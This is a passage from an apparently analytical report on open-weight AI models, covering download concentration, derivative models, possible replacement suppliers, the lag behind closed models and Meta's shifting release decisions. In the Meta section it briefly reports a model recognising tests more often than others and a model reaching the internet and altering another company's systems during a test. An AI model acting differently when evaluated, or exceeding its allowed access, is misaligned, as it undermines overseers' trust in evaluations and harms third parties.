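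The ranking is different among people who rent an open-weight model from a hosting company instead of downloading it. OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to such hosts, gave Lambert and Brand figures for its ten most used open models each month. DeepSeek had 31.1% of this traffic in January 2026 and Xiaomi had 27.2%, though Xiaomi had released its model only in December. Meta's share fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero in August. These customers can change models quickly, whereas developers who have fine-tuned a model must repeat the fine-tuning if they switch. OpenRouter's figures leave out the many small models that people run on their own computers, as *The Misunderstood Small Model Market* points out.

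If a new legal duty led every American developer to stop publishing weights, it would directly affect the base models behind about a quarter of new derivatives (26% in the table). Many American companies already build on Chinese weights. In five of the first seven months of 2026, the largest American open release had fewer than 130 billion weights, while the largest Chinese release each month had between 754 billion and 2.78 trillion, according to theCUBE Research. The AI Wire reports that most American releases with more than 100 billion weights started from a Chinese model.

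The loss could still be serious for organisations that will not or cannot use Chinese models. Hugging Face reports that Western organisations increasingly want alternatives to Chinese models, and downloads of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b suggest that this demand may be strong. Six months after its release, the model had about 20 times as many downloads as Lambert and Brand's benchmark for a top-ten model of its size.

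### How concentrated downloads are

*Economies of Open Intelligence* combined the 200 most downloaded models on Hugging Face from each of 265 weeks into a list of 2,875 models. These models, about 0.15% of the 1.88 million on the site, received 49.6% of downloads. Hugging Face's March report and the Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* both repeat a widespread misstatement of this result, that only 200 models, or 0.01% of those on the site, account for 49.6% of downloads.

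Newer figures also show strong concentration. According to Hugging Face's August report, 1.5% of models (about 44,000) accounted for 99.2% of downloads, and 85.6% of models had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads. An analysis posted on Hugging Face found that the 50 most downloaded accounts received 80% of all downloads.

These numbers show that people use a small fraction of the available models, but not how many developers trained those models, because 44,000 popular models could descend from thousands of base models or from a few dozen.

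Automated traffic makes download counts harder to interpret. Hugging Face normally records a download whenever a person or program requests a model's files, so software that fetches the same model for every test can add thousands. For example, the tests for vLLM, a program that runs language models, repeatedly download Meta's old OPT-125M, which hardly anyone uses for anything else.

*Economies of Open Intelligence* reduced this problem by counting one download per user per day and, for many results, ignoring downloads of models more than a year old. Counted this way, 851,000 models had a total of 2.2 billion downloads over five years. Hugging Face's ordinary count gives one small text-search model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, about 1.55 billion downloads in the first seven months of 2026.

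Download counts can also understate use. A company may download a model once and serve millions of customers from its own copy. Raw totals are therefore much less reliable than comparisons between models of similar size and age whose downloads are counted in the same way.

### Why independent uploads grew while suppliers stayed few

*Economies of Open Intelligence* also found that independent developers' share of downloads rose from 16.5% in the period up to 2022 to 38.7% in 2025, while companies' share fell from 69.2% to 37.0%. This looks like evidence against the critics, because it suggests that individuals are replacing large developers.

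A person can upload a model without having trained its base. Suppose a company publishes a model that gets 60,000 downloads, and a thousand volunteers each upload an adapted version that gets 100. The volunteers' versions account for 62.5% of all downloads, but they all depend on the company's weights.

Models from three online groups, lmstudio-community, comfy and mlx-community, accounted for more than 22% of downloads of models less than a year old in the year to August 2025. The groups mainly convert other developers' models to run efficiently in particular programs. The ten most downloaded models of that year included compressed copies of Meta's Llama 3.2 1B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 0.5B.

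Repackaging does not explain the whole change. When the researchers credited each derivative to the developer of its base model, developers outside the top 20 still went from about 20% of downloads to more than half. The combined share of Google, Meta and OpenAI, once 40% to 60%, became marginal.

This is the best evidence in these studies against the claim that supply is concentrated, but it has limits. The researchers traced the ancestry of only the 2,875 models on their list, so a less popular derivative could still count as its uploader's own work. Their data also cover image, speech and video models, which have different suppliers. Concentration began to rise again in 2025, when DeepSeek and Qwen accounted for 14% of downloads of recent models. The critics' claim is therefore well supported for language models but much weaker for open AI as a whole.

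### Small models and everyday use

Among models whose uploaders state their size, those with fewer than one billion weights account for 83% of all-time downloads and those with more than 100 billion account for about 1%, according to theCUBE Research. *Economies of Open Intelligence* reports that the average size of a downloaded model rose from 827 million weights in 2023 to 20.8 billion in 2025, but the median rose only from 326 million to 406 million. A minority of users moved to very large models, while most downloads were still of small ones.

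Many of these small models do routine work inside other software. The popular all-MiniLM-L6-v2 turns sentences into lists of numbers so that a program can find passages with similar meanings. When Laufer and colleagues collected their data, the most downloaded model on Hugging Face was a detector of sexually explicit images.

Much of this work does not depend on new releases. None of the 25 most downloaded models in the August report was new in 2026, and The AI Wire dates thirteen of them to 2022. Some of those are probably older, because Hugging Face recorded March 2022 as the creation date for every model uploaded before then. Many small models derive from large companies' work, especially Google's BERT and OpenAI's CLIP, but those base models are already public.

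They are also cheap to replace. By the 6ND rule, training a model with 400 million weights on a trillion tokens would take 2.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, or about $3,300 in computing at the chip prices assumed earlier.

Among the language models that Lambert and Brand studied, about 75% of downloads were of models with fewer than 10 billion weights. These are small enough for many builders to run, but they still come mainly from large developers. Alibaba and Meta made all ten most downloaded models with 1 to 5 billion weights. Download counts also exaggerate how far small models reduce dependence. Automated tests often use small models because they load quickly, and a small model that runs constantly inside a search tool may matter less to its users than a large coding model they downloaded once.

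New releases matter most to builders who want the latest capabilities. Interest in an open model usually peaks soon after release, and people engage with it for about six weeks on average, according to Hugging Face. If developers stopped releasing models, the change would therefore affect makers of new chatbots and coding tools long before it affected someone running a search system from 2022.

### Companies and countries that build on others' models

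Even companies that can train large models sometimes start from someone else's, as DeepSeek did with its distilled models. One of these models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, had 24.7 million downloads by May 2026, almost exactly as many as R1.

Some companies sell products that use other developers' weights. Thinking Machines, an American startup, offers a service called Tinker that lets customers fine-tune models, and Hugging Face reports that all of Tinker's model options came from open weights. Cursor, an American maker of programming software, built a coding model on Moonshot's Kimi. Both companies had the money and staff to do substantial training of their own, but using published weights saved them the cost of training a base model from scratch.

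Singapore's national AI programme also builds on large developers' models, adapting them for languages those developers serve poorly. It has published versions of SEA-LION, its model for Southeast Asian languages, based on Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen, and it includes the base model's name in each title. The programme can switch suppliers because it keeps its own training data, but it has to adapt each new base model.

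## Who could replace a large developer that stopped publishing

The critics' fifth claim is that nobody would replace a large developer that stopped publishing. This claim is weak if only one company stops, because several others publish models of similar strength. It is much stronger if they all stop, because the base models that nonprofits, public bodies and startups train have usually been well behind the leaders. Some of the best-known independent models are derived from a large developer's work.

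### Nonprofit and public projects

A lasting replacement must be a developer that trains base models from scratch. The table compares possible substitutes with Moonshot and DeepSeek, two leading Chinese developers. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated the training compute for those two. The other compute figures come from applying the 6ND rule to each developer's published numbers. The costs are based on the same chip prices as before.

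| Developer | Model | Starting point | Training compute (FLOP) | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ai2 (nonprofit) | Olmo 3 32B, November 2025 | Random weights | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | $1.6 million |
| Swiss public institutions | Apertus 70B, September 2025 | Random weights | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | $8.8 million |
| Arcee | Trinity Large, January 2026 | Random weights | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | $1.8 million |
| Mistral | Large 3, December 2025 | Random weights | Unpublished | Unknown |
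| Prime Intellect | INTELLECT-1, November 2024 | Random weights | 6 × 10²² | $83,000 |
| Prime Intellect | INTELLECT-3, November 2025 | Z.ai's GLM-4.5-Air | Mostly Z.ai's | Mostly Z.ai's |
| Nous Research | Hermes 4 405B, August 2025 | Meta's Llama 3.1 | Mostly Meta's | Mostly Meta's |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.5, January 2026 | Its own Kimi K2 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | $8.1 million |
| DeepSeek | V4-Pro, April 2026 | Random weights | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | $13.5 million |

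Ai2, the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, publishes much more than weights. Its *Olmo 3* release included the materials from every stage of training and a way to trace results back to the training data. In 2025 the U.S. National Science Foundation and Nvidia committed $152 million to an Ai2-led project to build open models for science. Ai2's newest base models are very small. *Introducing Olmicro* presents five, with 275 million to 2.7 billion weights, for researchers who want to study training on modest computers. For those researchers, Ai2 is already a better supplier than Alibaba, which doesn't publish its training data. But for a startup that makes coding agents, Olmo would be much weaker than the best Chinese models.

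Apertus was developed by two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) presents it as an example of a country owning its own AI, because the consortium used public supercomputers and released the weights, data and code. By the 6ND rule, Apertus took more computation to train than Kimi K2.5, yet its test results were closer to those of Meta's 2024 models than to the leading Chinese ones. Part of the reason is its design, which uses all 70 billion weights for every token. DeepSeek-V3.2 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion weights at a time, so it can store more knowledge for less computation. The Swiss team also left out data from websites whose owners had opted out of AI training. Governments can afford the computing power for a strong base model, but they also need experienced staff, good data and a competitive design.

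### Startups and smaller companies

Arcee, a small American company, has come closer to the large developers. Its Trinity Large has 400 billion weights and uses 13 billion at a time. Before instruction training, it performed almost identically to Z.ai's GLM-4.5 in Arcee's own tests, according to *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that GLM-4.5 took more than three times as much computation to train. But GLM-4.5 was already six months old when Arcee released Trinity Large, and Moonshot released the much stronger Kimi K2.5 the same day.

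Arcee said the whole Trinity project cost about $20 million, including staff, data and two smaller models. That is eleven times the table's estimate for the final training run of the largest model. Other developers' total costs are probably also far above the table's figures, especially if they run many experiments before settling on a design.

Mistral, which led the supply of base models in 2023, has much more money. It raised €1.7 billion in September 2025 and trained Large 3, with 675 billion weights, from scratch. Large 3 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 both follow the design of DeepSeek V3. Both companies still had to pay for their own training, but they could start with a design that DeepSeek had shown to work. Publication therefore makes it easier for other companies to become suppliers, and a general halt would remove some of that help.

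Reflection AI, an American startup, raised $2 billion in October 2025 to build open-weight models. More than a year later, the strongest American open model came from Amazon, according to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). Few startups can raise close to $2 billion. Hedlin notes that some open-weight developers struggle to attract investors because they give their main product away.

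### Training across many sites

Developers normally train a large model in one place because the chips exchange information after every training step and need very fast connections. If volunteers or small companies could combine computers in different places, they would not need a large data centre. Prime Intellect, another American startup, trained a model this way in 2024 with up to 112 chips in five countries. Each site trained its own copy for 100 steps, and then the sites exchanged and averaged the changes to their weights. The sites also rounded each number in those changes from 32 bits to 8. Together these measures cut the data sent by a factor of about 400.

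The resulting model, INTELLECT-1, has 10 billion weights and was trained on a trillion tokens. Training DeepSeek V4-Pro took about 160 times as much computation. Prime Intellect then turned to reinforcement learning, which suits scattered computers better because each can generate attempts at a problem independently. It started INTELLECT-2 from an Alibaba model's weights and INTELLECT-3 from a Z.ai model's. Nous Research, which also develops methods for training over the internet, built the largest version of its Hermes 4 from Meta's Llama. So far, distributed training has been more useful for improving large developers' base models than for replacing them.

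### How far open models trail closed ones

The lag between open and closed models shows what builders lose now by relying on published weights, and is a starting point for estimating how much more they would lose if publication stopped. Estimates for 2026 range from three to ten months. Epoch AI and Raschka measured general ability. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) evaluated skill at cyberattacks in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and Barry covered the same skill in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The last two rows come from a comparison of 17 benchmarks, eight of which keep their questions private.

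| What the estimate measures | Date | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| General ability (Epoch AI) | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| General ability (Raschka) | December 3, 2026 | 3 months |
| Short hacking tasks (AISI) | July 2026 | 4 months |
| Long simulated attacks on networks (AISI) | July 2026 | Almost 7 months |
| Cyber skills (Barry) | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Public benchmarks | 2026 | 4 to 6 months |
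| Private benchmarks | 2026 | 8 to 10 months |

Some of the difference comes from the rule for deciding when an open model has caught up. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day of the period, it took the best open model then available and found the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. To test this, it recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the test results, and counted the open model as caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the samples. If the open model's score had to be higher outright, the average lag would be six months.

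The lag also depends on the day it is measured. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, 2026, the model was 64 days behind Claude Fable 5.1, a closed model that had reached the same score. By December 3 it was 93 days behind. The lag grows by a day every day and shrinks only when someone publishes a better open model, so trends in it are easy to misread. Dborin's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* predicted from a trend line that the gap would be gone on that date, but Raschka measured it at 93 days.

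Open models have also lagged closed ones by less on short tasks than on long ones. AISI gave models 70 short hacking tasks and found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2, from June 2026, matched the best closed models of February. It then tested them on a simulated company network, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. AISI considers the network tests weaker evidence because it has fewer of them, and because it can't tell whether a model stalls from a lack of hacking skill or from poor planning over long periods. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports a later test in which the best open model matched a closed model from June on three new networks. AISI concluded that the gap had broadly held.

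The larger lag on private benchmarks suggests that developers of open models tune them to well-known public tests, or that some test questions get into the training data. *Open models in perpetual catch-up* (Lambert, 2026) makes a similar complaint about public benchmarks and puts the usual gap at about six months. Private benchmarks may overstate the lag, though. People who run private tests often use an outside hosting company to keep their questions from the model's developer, and a badly configured host can lower an open model's score. Some closed developers have also had access to parts of supposedly private tests.

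A reasonable estimate of the lag for most builders is four to six months on routine tasks and seven to ten months on long or unfamiliar ones. All these figures compare models that people can use. Closed developers sometimes have stronger unreleased models, and the lag behind the best existing technology is then greater.

### What published weights would be worth after a halt

Models already released would remain usable if a large developer stopped publishing, and for some users they would be enough. Lambert, who develops open models, says many companies set up an open model once and never replace it if it does the job.

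Builders who compete with users of the newest closed models would fall behind quickly. In April 2026, Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index, about 8 points below the best closed model. By November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). If everyone had stopped publishing weights after Kimi K2.6, the gap would have grown to about 22 points in seven months. The comparison is approximate because Epoch AI recalculates the index as new results arrive.

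People who make derivatives already move on fast. Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace*, described the number of fine-tunes of a base model with a formula that other researchers had developed for citations of scientific papers:

c(t) = e^(λΦ((ln t − μ)/σ)) − 1

Here c(t) is the total number of fine-tunes t months after release. λ measures how attractive the base model is, μ sets how soon interest peaks, and σ sets how long it lasts. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1, so the total levels off at e^λ − 1.

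If λ were 6, μ were 0 and σ were 1, the base model would eventually have 402 fine-tunes, with 323 in the first six months, 64 in the next six and only 14 in the second year. The fitted values of σ cluster around 0.1, which would put nearly all the fine-tunes in the first two months. Some popular models keep gaining fine-tunes for longer, and several from Meta and Alibaba were still gaining them after a year.

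The curves describe past growth better than they predict future growth. For a minority of models, the fit produced absurd values, with λ above 100,000. Bhandari and colleagues also forecast from 20 days of data that DeepSeek R1 would reach 1.3 billion downloads within 75 days. Lambert and Brand counted 24.8 million by May 2026, more than a year after its release.

The curves also come from a period when new base models appeared every few weeks. Builders abandoned old models largely because they had better ones. If releases stopped completely, builders would have no newer weights to move to, so they would probably keep fine-tuning the last good models for years. The curves are therefore better evidence of how much builders want new models than of how soon old ones would become useless.

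A replacement would also have to be good, because most fine-tunes are built on a few base models. Of the 4,121 base models in the data, 52 accounted for 80% of fine-tunes. A mediocre model from a new supplier would not give most builders anything they wanted.

### One supplier, one country or every large developer

If a single company stopped publishing, even Alibaba, builders could probably find a replacement within months, though they would have to repeat their fine-tuning. *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* covers ten notable releases from January and February 2026, and eight of them came from seven Chinese companies. One of the eight, Nanbeige 4.1 3B, competes directly with Alibaba's small models and beat them in tests by its own developer. Google's Gemma 4 is another option. Lambert (2026) points out in *Open Language Models* that it has fewer restrictions than earlier versions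 because Google adopted a standard open-source licence.

A company may also withhold only its best model. Alibaba released Qwen3-Max in September 2025 but never published its roughly one trillion weights. In February 2026 it published the weights of Qwen3.5, a smaller model that outperformed Qwen3-Max in Alibaba's own tests. Builders who relied on Alibaba's published weights therefore waited about five months for a model better than the one it withheld.

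The effect of losing every developer in one country would depend heavily on the country. On December 3, 2026, the best Chinese open model was 93 days behind the leading closed model, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. If all American developers had stopped publishing that day, the best open model would still have been Chinese and still 93 days behind. If all Chinese developers had stopped, or American law had kept their models out, American builders would have fallen back by up to 84 days. They would also have lost a wide choice of model sizes, and projects that start from Chinese weights, such as INTELLECT-3, would have needed a new base model.

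Several suppliers could plausibly leave at once, because companies in the same country depend on similar sources of money and chips and answer to the same government. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart and colleagues. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that Chinese developers will be the first to have trouble funding open models, and that weaker progress will show three to nine months later. Kimi K3.1 Pro, released that autumn, gave no sign of a slowdown, but it may have come out too early to show one. The newsletter also argues that if the United States banned open models above some level of computation, another country would eventually train and publish them.

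If every large developer stopped publishing, builders would depend on organisations like Ai2, Arcee and the Swiss consortium. Trinity Large gives a rough idea of how far behind closed models they would be. Z.ai's GLM-4.6, a slightly newer relative of the model that Trinity matched, scored about the same on Epoch AI's index as OpenAI's o3-mini from January 2025. A well-finished model based on Trinity might therefore have been about a year behind the closed models available at its release. The lag could grow, because the remaining suppliers would also lose the large developers' published designs and the chance to distil their open models.

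More money could narrow the gap. Hedlin proposes that the American government promise tens of billions of dollars to domestic developers who publish models that meet set standards for performance and safety, and pay only on delivery. That would cover the computing for hundreds of training runs the size of DeepSeek V4-Pro's. But a new supplier would still need time to hire researchers, gather data and learn from failed experiments, while the closed models kept improving.

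## Why large developers publish or withhold weights

Large developers already have business and safety reasons to publish some models and keep others private. A legal duty that made publishing more expensive would only add to these reasons, though the critics' fourth claim is that it would lead developers to withhold their weights. Meta's decisions show how quickly the balance of reasons can change. The company led American open-weight development with its Llama models, kept Muse Spark closed in April 2026, and published a later version that October, and it did not cite liability as a reason for these decisions.

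### What a company gains by giving a model away

A company that spends millions of dollars training a model and then gives it away must expect to benefit in some other way. Meta earns most of its money from advertising, which brought in $59.36 billion in a single quarter, according to PPC Land, a marketing trade publication. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said that publishing Llama did not undercut Meta's revenue, though it would undercut the revenue of a company that sells access to its models, according to *Zuckerberg signals Meta won't open source all of its 'superintelligence' AI models*.

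Economists call two products complements if people use them together, like printers and ink. When one becomes cheaper, people tend to buy more of the other. A free language model makes it cheaper to produce posts, advertisements and customer-service chatbots for Facebook and WhatsApp, and Meta can profit from the extra activity. The free model also limits what OpenAI and other rivals can charge.

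Zuckerberg gave two further business reasons in a 2024 letter about open-source AI. Meta had saved billions of dollars by publishing its designs for data-centre equipment, because manufacturers adopted them as standards, and he hoped for similar savings with AI. He also wanted Meta to avoid depending on a competitor's closed model the way its apps depend on Apple's rules for the iPhone.

Companies that sell chips or cloud computing benefit from open weights whoever trained the model. Any business with suitable servers can host a published model, and the Manhattan Institute observes that competition between hosts pushes the price towards the cost of computing. The developer then earns little from hosting, but every host still has to buy chips. Nvidia and Microsoft, which signed the July letter defending open weights, therefore had a commercial interest in the letter's success. Amazon, Google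 and Microsoft compete with Meta in AI, but all three distribute Meta's Muse Spark Open through their cloud services.

Publishing weights can also attract outside programmers. eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against 'Closed' AI* (2026) reports that Meta hopes wide distribution will draw programmers to its technology and let it shape technical standards. This matters most to a company trying to catch up. Nolan's *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (2026) suggests that Meta returned to open weights partly to regain momentum and reassure investors after its recent models fell short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's.

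National strategy is another motive, and companies can use it to seek political support. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wants open-source AI to remain centred in the United States and would welcome Chinese developers using Meta's model. Zuckerberg says America needs to lead in open models, and he asks the government for policies that would also help Meta. His argument may still be right, but Meta's interest in those policies makes it hard to tell how much national strategy influenced the decision to publish.

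### What a company can lose

A company that sells access to a model loses sales if customers can download the same model or rent it from a cheaper host. This was a minor concern for Meta in the Llama years, but it matters more now. *Life After Llama* reports that Meta offered selected partners early API access to Muse Spark in April 2026, positioning it to compete for business customers. Meta opened the API for Muse Spark 1.1 to the public in July. Zuckerberg's earlier argument that publishing weights would not undercut revenue therefore applies less well to Muse than to Llama.

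A developer can publish weights and still try to keep some of the revenue. Meta published Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model, under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that lets anyone use the model commercially. Muse Spark Open has a special licence with limited commercial terms that let "many developers" use it for free, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026).

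Another commercial reason to withhold weights is that publishing them would make it harder to stop rivals from distilling a model. OpenAI and Anthropic have lobbied the American government to act against rivals who distil their models on a large scale, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026). Zuckerberg, by contrast, defends the right to learn from anything one can observe. Meta needed no permission to make Glimmer, because it distilled its own Muse Spark, but a company that is behind its rivals has more to gain from distilling their models than to lose if they distil its own.

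Zuckerberg also believes that competitors copy new ideas within months and that a lead of even two months is "incredibly valuable". A company that believes this has good reason to keep its newest model closed and publish an older one, even if neither model is dangerous and no law discourages publication.

Misuse of a model can harm people, damage the developer's reputation and lead to new regulation. A developer that wants to avoid these outcomes may withhold a model even if it expects never to lose a lawsuit. This makes the effect of liability hard to isolate, because the models most likely to lead to lawsuits are also the ones a cautious developer would be most reluctant to publish even without the threat of lawsuits.

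### From Llama to Muse Spark Open

Meta introduced Llama in February 2023, at first only for approved researchers, but someone posted the weights online about a week later. Meta allowed most commercial use from Llama 2 onwards. When it published Llama 3.1 in July 2024, it said in *Expanding our open source large language models responsibly* (2024) that open models would widen access, prevent a few companies from concentrating power and make AI safer. According to SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, the largest version of Llama 3.1 was one of the best open models at the time.

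Zuckerberg had become more cautious a year later, in July 2025. He wrote that superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source", as Fortune (2025) reported. Meta was also rebuilding its AI division after Llama 4 was poorly received. It had just spent $14.3 billion on a 49% stake in Scale AI, a data company, and hired its co-founder, Wang, to lead the rebuilding.

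The rebuilt division released its first model, Muse Spark, on April 8, 2026, and kept the weights private. According to eWeek, Meta cited safety concerns. Before the launch, MediaPost's *Meta Hybrid Superintelligence Could Shift To Mostly Closed AI Models* had reported growing speculation that Meta would reverse its open strategy, although MediaPost thought the company might still offer a few versions under an open-source licence. Zuckerberg said at the launch that the Muse family would include open models later.

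Meta's safety report on Muse Spark supports part of the safety explanation. The company judged the model safe enough to run its Meta AI assistant, but found it still vulnerable to adaptive jailbreaks, in which an attacker keeps changing a request until the model complies. Apollo Research, an outside tester, found that Muse Spark recognised tests more often than any other model Apollo had examined. This makes test results less trustworthy, because a model may behave better when it recognises a test than in ordinary use. The problem is bigger for an open release, since the developer cannot withdraw the model if the tests prove misleading.

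On the other hand, Muse Spark trailed two downloadable models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, on most benchmarks, according to SemiAnalysis. Publishing a weaker model would not normally give attackers much that they could not already get, so the comparison weakens the safety explanation. It does not rule that explanation out, because average scores can hide a particular danger, and Muse Spark was much stronger in health than in programming.

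Meta changed course again on August 10. It published Glimmer and promised the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model. Zuckerberg explained the decision in an essay, *The Future is for Everyone*. He mainly argues that safety depends on a balance of power. If only one person had an AI that could break into almost any computer system, he says, everyone else would be less safe, but if everyone had it, defenders could use it to find and fix their own weaknesses first. He expects police and armies to keep an advantage because they can afford more computing power.

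Amodei's objection that vaccines take years to develop and distribute applies to this argument too. Zuckerberg acknowledges the biological risk is uncertain and says developers should change their approach if harmful examples begin to appear. That would work for a closed model, but a developer cannot recall weights it has already published.

Five days before the announcement, Meta disclosed that Muse Spark 1.1 had reached the internet and altered another company's systems during a cybersecurity test that an outside testing firm had misconfigured. An article in Tech Policy Press argued that Meta should test version 1.2 as rigorously as a closed model before releasing its weights.

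Meta released those weights on October 15 as Muse Spark Open, after giving the model extra safety training. According to Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, it was by far the strongest American open model then available and roughly halved the gap between the best American and Chinese open models. Meta had launched a more advanced model, Muse Wonder, three days earlier and kept it closed.

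| Date | What Meta did | Main reasons it gave |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Published Llama 3.1 | Wider access, less concentrated power, safer AI |
| April 2026 | Kept Muse Spark closed | Safety |
| August 2026 | Published Muse Glimmer and promised Muse Spark 1.2 | Balance of power, American leadership |
| October 2026 | Published Muse Spark Open | Wider access and progress in safety research |
| October 2026 | Kept Muse Wonder closed | Security and performance |

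The October decisions fit both main explanations for the closed release in April. Meta published the weights after improving the model's safety, so safety may have been the obstacle. By then it also had better models to offer, so it may have withheld the weights to protect sales or a technical lead. Alibaba similarly withheld Qwen3-Max and later published a smaller model.

### Whether liability influenced Meta

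Zuckerberg makes many complaints about policy in his essay. He says that American developers face more restrictions on training data than foreign ones, that limits on distillation would hold back American open models, and that delaying American releases by even a month could let foreign rivals move ahead. He does not ask for protection from liability. He would probably have mentioned lawsuits if he thought they were a major obstacle to open weights, so the omission is mild evidence that they were not Meta's main concern.

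He does complain about legal restrictions, but they concern what a company may use to train a model. They would affect a closed model too, so they cannot explain why Meta would publish one model and withhold another.

The omission is only mild evidence because companies have little reason to discuss their fear of lawsuits in public, where future plaintiffs could quote them. "Safety concerns" can also include the fear of being blamed for an attack. Osmani, a software engineer who reviewed Muse Spark, thought competition, safety and regulation all gave Meta reasons for caution. This is an outsider's impression, but a reasonable one.

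In April, Meta offered access to a model but withheld the weights, which partly matches what critics of safety laws predict. But a company worried about lost sales would do the same. If liability had been the main obstacle, something must have reduced it by October, when Meta published the weights of a later, more capable version. In its announcement, Meta mentioned additional safety training and successful tests, but no change in the law. If the training is what allowed the release, fear of liability and concern for safety would both have led Meta to take a precaution and publish later, which is what supporters of a duty of care want.

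Europe's AI Act, by contrast, gives developers a small legal incentive to publish weights, because it exempts some open-source models from documentation rules. Kitson connects Meta's strategy with this exemption. However, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) points out that the exemption does not cover models that the law classes as posing systemic risk, which frontier models usually are. The exemption is therefore a better reason to publish a small model like Glimmer than one with 816 billion weights.

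### How developers decide that a model is safe to publish

Large developers have their own rules for deciding which models are too dangerous to release. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which it revised in April 2026, covers chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and loss of human control over AI. Staff first test a model without its safeguards and assign it one of three risk levels:

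- **Moderate or lower:** the model could not substantially help anyone carry out one of the catastrophes Meta has described. Meta may release it.
- **High:** releasing the model could substantially help. Meta may release it only with safeguards that bring the risk down to moderate.
- **Critical:** the model could substantially help even while Meta is still developing it, or its release would make a catastrophe possible that nothing else could and Meta cannot reduce the risk. Meta must control the danger before it continues development.

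Meta first tests a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks with simple hacking exercises, allowing ten tries at each. A model that solves fewer than 75% of the exercises in every category receives the lowest rating. If it reaches 75% in any category, Meta treats it as high-risk until staff have tested it on harder tasks, such as breaking into a simulated company network without setting off alarms.

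The intended form of release also affects the tests. For a closed model, Meta considers attackers who can only send it requests. For an open one, it also considers attackers who can train the model further, and its staff fine-tune the model to try to increase its dangerous abilities. A safeguard such as a filter that checks every answer can make a closed release acceptable, but a person with the weights can run the model without the filter. The same model could therefore pass the tests for a closed release but fail those for an open one, which is one way Meta's safety explanation for Muse Spark could be true.

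Some of Meta's standards are fairly lenient. In its example of an acceptable result for a high-risk model, the model refuses or answers safely at least 80% of the time on a test about biological weapons and at least 40% of the time under typical attacks, which would allow unsafe answers to up to 60% of those attacks. Meta also interprets its own rules. The chief AI officer or a senior colleague approves each release, although Zuckerberg said in August that independent board members would gain the power to approve the criteria and check whether releases met them.

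Meta said that Muse Spark Open met its thresholds. It published detailed results in the model card, a document that accompanies the weights, but promised to publish the full evaluation report later, so outsiders could not examine all the evidence before the decision to release the weights became irreversible.

OpenAI designed its misuse tests of gpt-oss to estimate the worst that an attacker could do. Even when its researchers fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, it remained weaker than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already placed below its high-risk threshold. The fine-tuned version was slightly better in biology than other open models, but OpenAI judged that it did not substantially extend what people could already do with them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had postponed the release of gpt-oss in July to allow more testing.

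This kind of testing addresses the main objection to open weights more directly than measuring how often a model refuses harmful requests, because it assumes that an attacker will remove the refusals. But a well-funded attacker might train the model better than OpenAI's researchers did, or combine it with tools that did not exist when they tested it. A test that compares a new model with other open models also becomes easier to pass as those models improve. Each developer could truthfully say that its release added little, even if attackers' abilities grew a great deal over many releases.

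Moonshot tried to remove a dangerous ability from Kimi K3.1 Pro by leaving material about cyberattacks out of its training data. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The previous model had scored 33%, so general improvements added far more hacking ability than the filtering removed. Still, Moonshot, a Chinese company, accepted a worse score on a test that customers care about, without an American duty of care requiring it to do so. It published the weights 12 days after announcing the model.

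Amazon's decision to publish Ergo on December 1, 2026, seems easier to explain commercially. It presented Ergo as an American alternative to Chinese models. Ergo completed 65% of tasks on Amazon's own coding test, compared with 85% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, but cost a tenth as much, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026). Amazon rents out computing power and also sells access to Claude, so it can earn money from customers of either model. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was already public, beat Ergo on two coding tests. That limits how much Ergo could add to an attacker's programming ability, though the tests provide little evidence about other dangers.

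OpenAI, Meta and Amazon each published a model that was weaker than the best one they could sell. OpenAI released GPT-5 two days after gpt-oss, Meta had Muse Wonder, and Amazon had Claude. A law covering only the most capable models would therefore often apply to models whose weights American companies already keep private. It would affect open AI more if it also covered the second-best models, which these companies publish.

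### Trading antitrust protection for regular releases

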